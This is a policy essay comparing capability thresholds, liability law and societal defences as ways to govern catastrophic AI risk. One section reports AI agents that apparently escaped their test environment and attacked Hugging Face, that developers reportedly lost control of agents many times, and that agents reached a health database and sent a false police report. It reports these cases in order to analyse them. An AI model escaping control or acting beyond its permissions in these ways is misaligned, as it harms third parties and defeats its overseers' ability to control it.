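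The company writes its own scenarios, sets its own tiers and judges its own results. The AI Office can review that work, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds

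Developers had written their own capability thresholds before the Code existed. By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety policies for frontier models, and nine of the policies contained such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could open a new route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. In biology and chemistry, a High model can give a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole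 laboratory process without human help when connected to the right equipment. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The Critical level includes models that can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems without human help.

Anthropic draws a similar line between known and novel weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help for better-resourced groups to make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. These replaced the CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds that METR quotes from an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. CBRN-4 covered help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, so the higher threshold differs between the two versions.

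OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological and chemical threats by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Because that baseline is fixed, a model does not become acceptable merely because competitors have released equally dangerous ones. Nor could it fall below the threshold as the field advances, which could happen under the AI Act's definition. But the baseline does not measure marginal risk, the danger a new release adds. If five similar models are already on sale, a sixth might cross OpenAI's threshold while giving a would-be attacker almost nothing new.

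### Harm thresholds in American state laws

Some American states define the danger by the size of the harm. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The law leaves large developers to work out which capabilities could pose such a risk, but they must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide this.

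California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Its definition covers harm only if the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. An attack on banks may therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model while it helps empty thousands of accounts, even though the losses would be the same if the model had worked alone.

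New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, without requiring that the harm come from a single incident. Amendments in 2026 brought the definition largely into line with California's, including its threshold of 50 people and its single-incident requirement. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Because the harm must come from a single incident, none of a hundred unrelated attacks that each cost $20 million would come close to the threshold, even though together they would cost $2 billion. If attackers used one flaw against a thousand banks in the same week, a court could treat that as one incident because the losses share a cause, or as a thousand because each bank has its own loss. This question does not arise under the AI Act, whose definition does not require a single incident or set a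 casualty figure, but the definition also gives companies less idea of how much harm lawmakers have in mind.

### Measuring capability before release

The main argument for this approach is that developers can measure capability before release, whereas evidence of harm comes only after people have been hurt. That delay is tolerable for many products. If a kettle overheats, the manufacturer can recall it after a few accidents, and most customers will never have been in danger. There would be no such series of small accidents before a model helped someone start an epidemic. A recall may not help either, because a developer cannot retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

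The developer is also the one party that can act early. It can delay a release, restrict access or train the model to refuse harmful requests, though it cannot repair a bank's software or build hospital wards. A test that compares the model with a preset threshold gives the developer a reason to do so when it may be under pressure from competitors and investors to launch. If the company had to prove that an attack was likely, it would have to predict what criminals and foreign governments would do, which few companies can do well.

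The Code expressly applies the precautionary principle, under which a lack of complete scientific evidence is not a reason to ignore a serious risk. This principle could justify almost any restriction if no one had to show a connection between the model and the harm. Capability tests show part of that connection. For example, a biology test can establish whether a model helps a novice with a difficult step, even if nobody knows how many novices would want to try it.

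In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), 76 specialists rated 27 possible measures against four kinds of systemic risk. Depending on the risk, between 70 and 86 percent agreed that risk assessments before release would be effective, and between 62 and 87 percent said the same of outside audits. But they were asked to assume that companies would carry out the measures well and that competent regulators would oversee them, and only about six of the 76 worked in industry. The results are therefore better evidence of specialists' support for early testing than of its effectiveness in preventing harm.

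### What a model test leaves out

How much damage a model could do depends heavily on circumstances. Suppose a model can turn a software patch into a working exploit in three hours. If most banks install patches within two hours, attackers will find few victims, but if most take three weeks, attackers could reach hundreds, even though the model's test result is the same. If attackers already have another model that does the same job, keeping this one off the market will protect very few people, although giving banks a new defensive model might protect many.

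*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes capability as a hazard, the safety-engineering term for a potential source of harm. A tank of petrol is a hazard, but whether it burns down a house depends on where it stands, who has matches and how soon the fire brigade arrives. In Chin's account of biological weapons, a capable model is the hazard, the release of a weapon is the event, and injury and death are the consequences. Chin finds that risk management is less mature for the later stages than for the model itself.

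*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also finds that new safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management and may even undermine it. Safety standards usually define risk by the probability and severity of harm, but a capability score measures neither. The criticism carries some weight because Marta Ziosi helped lead one of the working groups that wrote the EU Code.

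The Code partly addresses this objection. Its chapter applies to models rather than finished AI systems, but companies must consider the software that others may build around a model. They must also gather information that testing the model would not provide, for example from past incidents, interviews with experts, and studies of what competing models can do. The listed sources of risk include the balance between attackers and defenders, the number and motives of people who might misuse the model, and the vulnerability of whatever it might affect. To assess these thoroughly, a company would have to consider matters such as how fast banks install patches.

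The reply is only partly convincing because of how the company makes its final decision. Its tiers must include capabilities and "may additionally" include estimates of the actual risk. A company could therefore collect much information about hospitals and banks and still decide mainly by what its model did in a test. Even a conscientious company would lack much of the information it needs. For example, it does not know which banks use an old version of a program, and financial supervisors, who can demand such information, don't yet have a complete map either.

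Capability tests are still useful despite this, though low scores are more informative than high ones. If thorough testing shows that a model cannot help with an attack, releasing it adds little to that danger, however weak the defences are. A high score is harder to interpret because the damage could range from negligible to catastrophic. Even a low score is only as reliable as the testing behind it, since attackers may later find a better way to use the model.

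Developers could respond to a high score by comparing the model with those already available. The Code allows this comparison when the risk is theft. A company need not meet the security requirements for a model less capable than one anybody can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little. The same comparison is riskier as a general rule for releases. If every developer justified a slightly more capable model by pointing to the last one, each release would add little danger, but after ten releases attackers could have tools that nobody would have agreed to release in one step.

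## The view that harm should be traced to a defect and a responsible party

A developer may test its own model and wrongly judge it safe, and the people harmed may have had no say in the decision. Liability law lets injured people recover their losses from whoever was responsible. Supporters of this approach want courts to handle harm from AI as they handle harm from cars and medicines, where a victim presents evidence, the company responds, and a judge or jury decides whether the company must pay.

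Liability can work without anyone forecasting a disaster. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to look for dangers itself, and it knows its product better than a regulator does. If spending $1 million on better safeguards would avoid $5 million in damages, the company saves money by adding them. Courts also examine events that have already happened, whereas a capability test doesn't show whether anyone will ever be harmed.

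The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) takes a strong version of this view. Its preamble states that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. Under this kind of liability, victims must show that a defective product caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, put the view more bluntly when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. Whether a company makes cars or toys, he said, the law is "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

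There is a little evidence that lawsuits change what AI companies do. Adam Raine, an American teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after allegedly discussing his plan at length with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and wrongful death (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI's Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast*, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that by late September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by steps OpenAI had taken since the lawsuit. But Bonta was also pressing the company at the time, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of paying damages contributed.

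### A chatbot's user and a hospital's patient

In a product liability claim, the victim normally has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between the two. If a user falls ill after a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the defect is that the chatbot answered an ordinary question with a dose no competent pharmacist would recommend. The damage includes medical bills and lost wages. A record of the conversation shows what the chatbot wrote, and a doctor can testify that the dose caused the illness. The company might dispute causation by arguing that the user had already decided to take that much, but the question in dispute would still be clear to both sides.

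Suppose a criminal uses a model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and attacks a hospital with it. The hospital's computers fail, delaying a patient's treatment and causing a lasting injury. The damage is as real as the chatbot user's, but the other two elements are much harder to prove against the model's developer.

Any harm the developer caused the patient came through a criminal, who chose the hospital, broke the law and intended the harm, so most people would blame the criminal first. But the police may never identify the criminal, who may live abroad and have no money. The developer is easier to find and better able to pay. That explains why a patient would want to sue the developer, but it does not show that the developer should be responsible.

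The harm also had other causes, including a flaw in the hospital's software. The supplier may have been slow to fix it, and the hospital may have postponed the patch or kept no working backup. The patient would also have to find out which model wrote the ransomware and show that it made a difference. If the criminal could have got equally good code from a free model or a hired programmer, the model's developer can argue that the attack would have happened anyway. This is the question of marginal risk again, but a court has to answer it for a single attack.

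The developer can also argue that the model worked as intended, and that a kitchen knife does not become defective when someone uses it in a robbery. The patient would have a better case if the developer had promised that the model would refuse such requests and the safeguard failed, or if the developer knew of an easy way around the safeguard. The defect would then lie in the safeguard rather than in the ability to write code, and the court would have to decide how good a safeguard the public can expect.

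### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old rules still cover earlier products, although a substantial update can bring one under the new rules, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* by the law firm Jones Day. Each member state must write the Directive into its own law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so. Germany followed in October, while Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the Irish government expected to meet the deadline.

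Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. Information does not count as a product, so in the medicine case the developer might argue that information hurt the user, as a misprint in an e-book might hurt a reader. The user would reply that a defective program produced the information. A court could disagree, but the user's argument seems to fit the text better, because lawmakers expressly named AI systems and wrote that a company remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected and harmful behaviour.

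A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product and how people can be expected to use it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a distracted worker or a child. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a developer cannot escape liability merely by telling users to check every answer with a doctor. The existence of a safer competing product is not enough to prove a defect.

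Lawmakers also made defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company does not, the court presumes the product is defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. One of the lawmakers' examples is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company may try to rebut each presumption. In Germany, courts can also order disclosure from suppliers and public authorities that are not parties to the case, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

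All this should help the chatbot's user more than the hospital's patient. Under Article 13, a company's liability does not shrink because a third party contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw in a product. In the hospital attack, however, the flaw is in the hospital's software, so the rule applies first to the maker of that software, which may escape liability if it had issued a patch that the hospital failed to install.

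To claim against the model's developer, the patient must first show that the model itself was defective. The preamble limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A ransomware attack is predictable but not lawful, so a court might ignore it when deciding whether the model was safe enough. Another EU law, the AI Act, doesn't limit foreseeable misuse to lawful behaviour, so it can require the developer to plan for the same attack.

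Courts presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the developer had neglected its duty under the AI Act to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, the patient might instead argue that that duty is such a rule. The argument is reasonable but untested.

Two exceptions could matter for frontier models. A company is not liable if it proves that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence for certain products. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company knew, so a developer cannot secure it by skipping tests that others know how to run. The other exception covers free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If a non-profit group publishes a model this way and a criminal downloads it, the patient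 may have no developer to sue under the Directive.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. National laws therefore still govern claims that do not rest on a defective product (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). The United Kingdom may follow the EU on software. Its Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026). The Law Commission expects to report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

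### Lawsuits in the United States

American claimants are relying on older laws, and their success depends largely on whether courts accept that a chatbot is a product. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten claims, including two for product liability and two for negligence. Another alleges a public nuisance, meaning interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as safe streets or clean water. The Florida Attorney General also wants Altman to pay personally for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct".

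Most of these claims concern a product's effects on its own users. A separate lawsuit is closer to the hospital case. It alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to a headline accompanying Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*. In both cases, a criminal rather than the developer directly harms the victims.

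Two further lawsuits in November 2026 concerned actions that AI agents had taken without instruction. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. According to NPR, the state claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is seeking damages and a court order against further incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

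No court has yet tested these allegations, but the case shows why supporters of liability value evidence gathered for trial. California says OpenAI answered its formal demands for information with little more than public documents and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If the case goes ahead, a judge can order the company to produce more.

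Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents that gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The non-profits want the court to freeze the development of more advanced models before a disaster happens, according to their press release in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*.

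In the Hugging Face attack, no criminal stood between the developer and the damage, which removes the hardest part of the hospital case. Even so, neither November lawsuit rests on product liability. Only individuals can claim under the EU's Directive, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not. OpenAI might also argue that it was testing the models and had not sold them. Laws on public nuisance and unfair competition avoid these problems because a state or an organisation can use them to protect the public.

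The non-profits' request to freeze development also changes what a judge has to decide. California's case is largely about the past, so a judge can examine what OpenAI monitored and what its agents did. The non-profits rely on past incidents too, but their request depends mainly on what future models might do. To grant it, a judge would have to make the kind of forecast that liability was supposed to make unnecessary, with less technical help than a regulator would have.

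### Damages that a company cannot pay

A company can't pay more than it owns. Large AI developers could probably pay $1 billion, the property damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but an attack on many hospitals or an epidemic could cost hundreds of times as much. EU lawmakers forbade member states to cap a company's liability, so victims have a legal right to the full amount even if the company can't pay it.

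When a company could cause more damage than its assets can cover, victims may not be fully compensated, and the company has less reason to take precautions. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a 1 percent risk of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss to society is $5 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $100 million, which is 1 percent of its assets. It would therefore lose money by spending $1 billion to remove the risk entirely, even though doing so would spare society an expected loss of $5 billion.

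Liability also depends on someone being able to sue. No one could sue after a disaster that killed most people or destroyed the courts, and a company that foresaw this would have no reason to fear damages. Most disasters would be less extreme. Courts would still work after an epidemic that killed a million people, but the victims' families might never learn where the pathogen came from, let alone whether its maker had used a particular model.

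### Gabriel Weil's proposal

To address these limits, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes compulsory insurance and, for near misses, punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. If a developer's carelessness causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for some of the risk it created as well as for the accident. The developer would have to pay before an actual catastrophe could bankrupt it or close the courts.

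In the $500 billion disaster, the company could pay $10 billion, leaving $490 billion unpaid. Suppose the same carelessness would cause 100 small accidents, costing $1 million each, for every such disaster. To make up the difference, a court would have to add $4.9 billion ($490 billion ÷ 100) to the damages for each small accident. The company could pay this twice, and the third accident would bankrupt it. That might be a good result if it put a dangerous company out of business before a disaster. But punitive damages are still limited by what the company can pay, which is one reason to combine them with insurance. An insurer with its own money at stake could inspect the company's safeguards, charge more if they were poor, or refuse coverage.

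The figure of 100 small accidents per disaster is invented, and a court would need a real one. If there were 10,000, the extra payment would be $49 million instead of $4.9 billion. No one has the records to tell which figure is closer, so a judge would again have to forecast a disaster to set the damages. The method also needs near misses to punish. Careless testing of agents seems to produce some, but the first serious accident with an AI-designed pathogen could itself be the disaster.

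Developers might also become more secretive, because a company that could owe billions for a small accident would have a strong reason not to report it, and perhaps not to look for it. The worry is practical, since OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer incidents than California says it admitted to. Heavy punishment for near misses would therefore require a duty to report them and a penalty for hiding them.

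Insurance would cover only part of the damage. Compulsory cover of $50 billion would raise the amount available after the $500 billion disaster from $10 billion to $60 billion, only 12 percent of the damage. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, Anthropic told potential investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have good reason to mention every conceivable risk in such documents, so this is not an actuarial estimate. But insurers are already wary of losses that affect many customers at once, because they cannot rely on premiums from unaffected customers to pay those claims. Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) compares frontier AI with ransomware and cloud outages, where a failure at one shared provider can lead to claims from many customers.

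A government that requires more cover than insurers will offer effectively bans the activity. If it accepts less cover, taxpayers or victims bear the uninsured losses. Under the Directive, member states may compensate victims of an insolvent company through a special fund, preferably one that does not use public money. Such a fund could help victims, but it would make developers more careful only if riskier developers had to pay more into it.

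### Who can claim after a large attack

Liability works well when a person has suffered a limited loss, can identify the product and can sue a company able to pay. It can still work when there are many victims. If a faulty medical AI injured 10,000 patients, each could claim under the Directive, and once one patient had proved the defect, a court could accept that other products from the same series were defective too. People hurt by chatbots are in a similar position, although they still face arguments about whether the advice caused their actions.

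The Directive leaves gaps when the damage is to a system. It lets people claim for death, injury, damage to property that is not purely professional, and the loss of private data. A bank cannot claim for the cost of restoring its computers, nor can a shop claim for a day without card payments. An employee whose wages arrive late has suffered only a financial loss, which the Directive does not cover by itself. An attack could therefore stop payments across a country without giving anyone a claim under the Directive, even if a court agreed that the model was defective. Some of those affected might still be able to sue under a contract or a national negligence law, but to win a negligence case they would have to prove that someone had been careless.

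## The view that danger depends on society's defences more than on the model

A fourth group thinks the damage from an attack depends mainly on the defences the attacker meets, so it starts with the target, such as a hospital with unpatched software. Winning a lawsuit against a model's developer would not patch that software, nor would keeping the model off the market, and the next attacker could use another model or none.

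Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They expanded it into a broader theory a year later.

### The same output in different settings

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a particular person using public information. Such an email may mention only an urgent deadline and an attached document, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. To be sure that its model would never write a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

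They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Much of the information about pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. A model could help with some of that work, but most of a would-be attacker's questions would be ordinary biology questions, and a model that refused them all would be useless to medical researchers.

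Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an output is safe depends on where and how someone uses it. They want most defences against misuse to be at the points an attacker has to pass after getting help from a model. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message. For pathogens, they could include screening by companies that make DNA to order.

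Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some of the claim's limits. They accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, since that material is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also think models should be tested before release to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. They see no use in testing whether a model can be misused, because they think every model can be. They want outsiders to lead the testing because developers have an incentive not to look. A developer that discovered its model could run a whole cyberattack, and had no way to prevent it, would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers.

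McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers already assess a system for the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speed limits and weather. Researchers working on frontier models mostly ignore such details and study what the model might do anywhere.

The phishing example suits the argument better than most would, because a model asked to write one email has little information about what will happen next. An AI agent that breaks into a bank's network has far more information, including what it can observe of the network, the passwords it has collected and the files it is copying, though it may still be unable to tell whether the bank hired someone to test its security. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly argues that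 some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful.

### The marginal-risk test

If misuse is always possible, a developer or regulator needs another way to decide whether a release is acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. In 2024, they helped a larger group of researchers develop a test for this. For example, if a company wants to publish a model that anyone can download and that is good at finding flaws in software, it would assess how much more harm people could do with the model than with the tools they already have.

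The assessor first identifies a specific threat, such as criminal gangs searching for flaws in a program that small banks use for remote working, then stealing money from those banks. "Cyberattacks" would be too vague.

The next step is to estimate the existing risk. Gangs can already hire programmers, buy exploits, or use older tools that feed random data into a program until it crashes. Say that they attack 400 small banks a year in these ways.

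The assessor then looks at existing defences. Banks patch their software, ask staff for a second proof of identity and check unusual payments. If these measures stop 90 percent of the attacks, 40 succeed each year without the new model.

The assessor estimates the added risk only after this step. If gangs with the model attack 600 banks and the defences still stop 90 percent, 60 attacks succeed, 20 more than without the model. But if the model finds unpatched flaws, the defences might stop only 80 percent. Then 120 of the 600 attacks would succeed, and the model would add 80 instead of 20.

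Finally, the assessor considers how easily people could defend against the added risk. The maker of the remote-working program could run the same model to find and fix the same flaws. If that would take a month, the developer might give the maker a month's notice before publishing. If the maker went out of business years ago and nobody maintains the program, publishing is much harder to justify, and the test can support a restriction instead.

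All the numbers in this example are invented. The real ones would be hard to find because banks rarely disclose the attacks they stop, and nobody can count the attacks that gangs would have made without a model. When Narayanan and Kapoor's group applied the test in 2024, it found that openly available models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent. The first finding concerned much weaker models than those of 2026, so it is weak evidence on whether a developer should publish a current one.

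### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument about misuse part of a general account of AI. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable either.

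The theory depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn them into products, and organisations decide whether to adopt the products and adapt their work to them. Each stage can only move so fast. A hospital, for example, needs time to reorganise its wards after a laboratory announces a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adjust.

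For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, so that society can withstand and recover from harm even if nobody predicted its exact form. They also want governments to spend money on reducing uncertainty. They oppose drastic restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence, because these would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that their argument against restrictions does not extend to laws on the harms of present systems, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

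*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of the policy but not the theory behind it. It argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike any earlier one, and that countries need to strengthen their defences quickly because AI is not normal. A government could therefore fund resilience without first settling what kind of technology AI is.

A more damaging problem for cybersecurity is that the limits on the speed of adoption apply unequally. A bank must buy a new tool, test it, train staff and satisfy its regulator, while a criminal gang can start using the same tool the same afternoon. Slow adoption makes sudden mass unemployment less likely, but it may make slow adopters such as banks more vulnerable.

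### Societal adaptation

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues made a related proposal in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They observe that restricting a capability becomes harder as more developers acquire it, and that restrictions also prevent beneficial uses. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Society can do this by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, or remedying the damage. For a cyberattack on an electricity network, police might deter the attackers, the operator might block them, and engineers might restore power from backups.

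Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a complement to controls on models. One of them, Lennart Heim, also defended using training compute to choose which models regulators should examine. The two positions are compatible because controls on a model delay when attackers get a capability, while adaptation reduces what they can do with it afterwards.

A 2026 briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, two American non-profits, similarly proposes studying people and machines together. This matters for defence as well as for uplift, because even an excellent tool for finding flaws can't protect a bank that has no one to install the fixes.

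Like the financial authorities, people who hold this view focus on whole systems. They consider how an attack spreads through shared software and how fast people can repair that software. Unlike developers and lawmakers, they would strengthen the bank before restricting the model, because a bank that patches quickly is safer from every model and from human hackers. In Tapestry Networks' *Tech Disruption Summary July 2026* (2026), participants in business discussions warned that restricting Anthropic's Mythos would do little if other models could do the same work. One expected comparable abilities to be broadly available by the end of the year. The participants spoke anonymously, so it is hard to judge how much they knew.

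People other than the developers pay for most of the cost of better defences. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that downstream defences impose a great cost on the rest of society. They think developers should morally bear some of it because they profit from the beneficial uses, but they find no legal tool to make developers pay. For example, a hospital that hires three more security specialists because of a new model cannot charge the developer for them. This view therefore lacks a way to make developers contribute, and liability law could solve only part of that problem.

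### Criticism of developers' motives

Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe serves the companies that build the models. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, says that doomsday arguments are tempting for leading AI developers because they help them recruit certain kinds of people. He has some inside knowledge of the industry as a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, but this is his judgement and he gives no data on recruitment. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story the industry itself has imposed. His *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working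 in the industry makes them less reliable.

Few companies advertise a product by warning that it might kill people, which is a reason to doubt that such warnings are only marketing. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, summarising an analysis in MIT Technology Review, makes this point but grants that companies gain from portraying AI as world-changing. A sincere warning can also attract customers. A bank that hears a model is too dangerous for the public may want it more, even if the developer loses sales by delaying the release.

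Critics have argued since at least 2023 that warnings about AI entrench large companies. In October of that year Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, cited lobbying by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as evidence that they were trying to secure rules that would leave AI under the control of a few firms. Meta also had an interest, because it was giving its models away and would have lost from limits on open release. AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, made a similar criticism after that autumn's AI summit in Britain, saying the focus on frontier models was increasingly like "safety washing".

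Regulation can favour incumbents, because weeks of testing and an outside evaluation are a small expense for OpenAI but a large one for a new competitor. However, the EU's and California's thresholds exempt most small developers, since few can afford enough computation to reach them. The burden would fall mainly on a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Rules against publishing models for download would help incumbents more directly, by removing the free alternatives to their products.

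Other critics worry that distant risks draw attention away from nearer ones. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told an audience of researchers that she kept hearing about mass unemployment and human extinction but rarely about nearer problems such as chatbot addiction (recounted in Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*). Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that forecasts involve more unknowns the further ahead they go, and that planning is more useful for documented harms such as the misuse of facial recognition.

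Some evidence suggests that AI researchers' worries differ from those in the headlines. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Existential risk was not the main worry for most of them, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The team asked only for the greatest worry, though, so a researcher who answered "misinformation" might still take an attack on hospitals seriously.

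Most of this criticism concerns human extinction, which is not what the financial authorities are warning about. The ESRB and the BIS do not sell AI models, and their argument about shared software does not depend on AI intending harm. Critics of extinction claims can still take other AI risks seriously. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, but she also warns that using AI models in nuclear operations could cause catastrophic failures, according to a summary of a WIRED article by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

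Motives are also a poor guide to whether a danger is real. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors are sceptical of doomsday forecasts, complains that arguments about corporate conspiracies have crowded out careful study of how harm would occur. A developer with a strong motive to exaggerate could still be right about an exploit, and an independent tester can check the claim. Suspicion about motives is most useful when outsiders can't check, for example when a company describes an unreleased model. It applies to industry critics and safety groups too. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that, until recently, much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons had come from groups funded by a few like-minded organisations.

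### Years to build defences

The main practical objection is that defences take years to build while new capabilities arrive in months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a British government assessment that the cyber capabilities of AI models now double every four months, rather than every eight. It also cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. It concludes that defenders cannot keep pace with attackers, who have stronger incentives and fewer obstacles to automation.

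Suppose a bank needs two years to replace an old payment program. If capabilities double every four months, they will double six times before the bank finishes, a 64-fold increase. That figure measures performance on tests, not the number of victims, and no one knows whether the trend will last that long. But if the bank designs its defences for the models available at the start, they will probably be the wrong defences by the end.

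Some of the delay is organisational. In Global Security Mag's report on a British official's warning that AI may help attackers more than defenders, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs suggests that organisations approve certain low-risk, reversible repairs in advance, so an AI tool can make them without waiting for a manager. He says attackers face delays too, because an agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence could get its operator arrested. Krell's firm sells security services, but organisations could try his suggestion at little expense.

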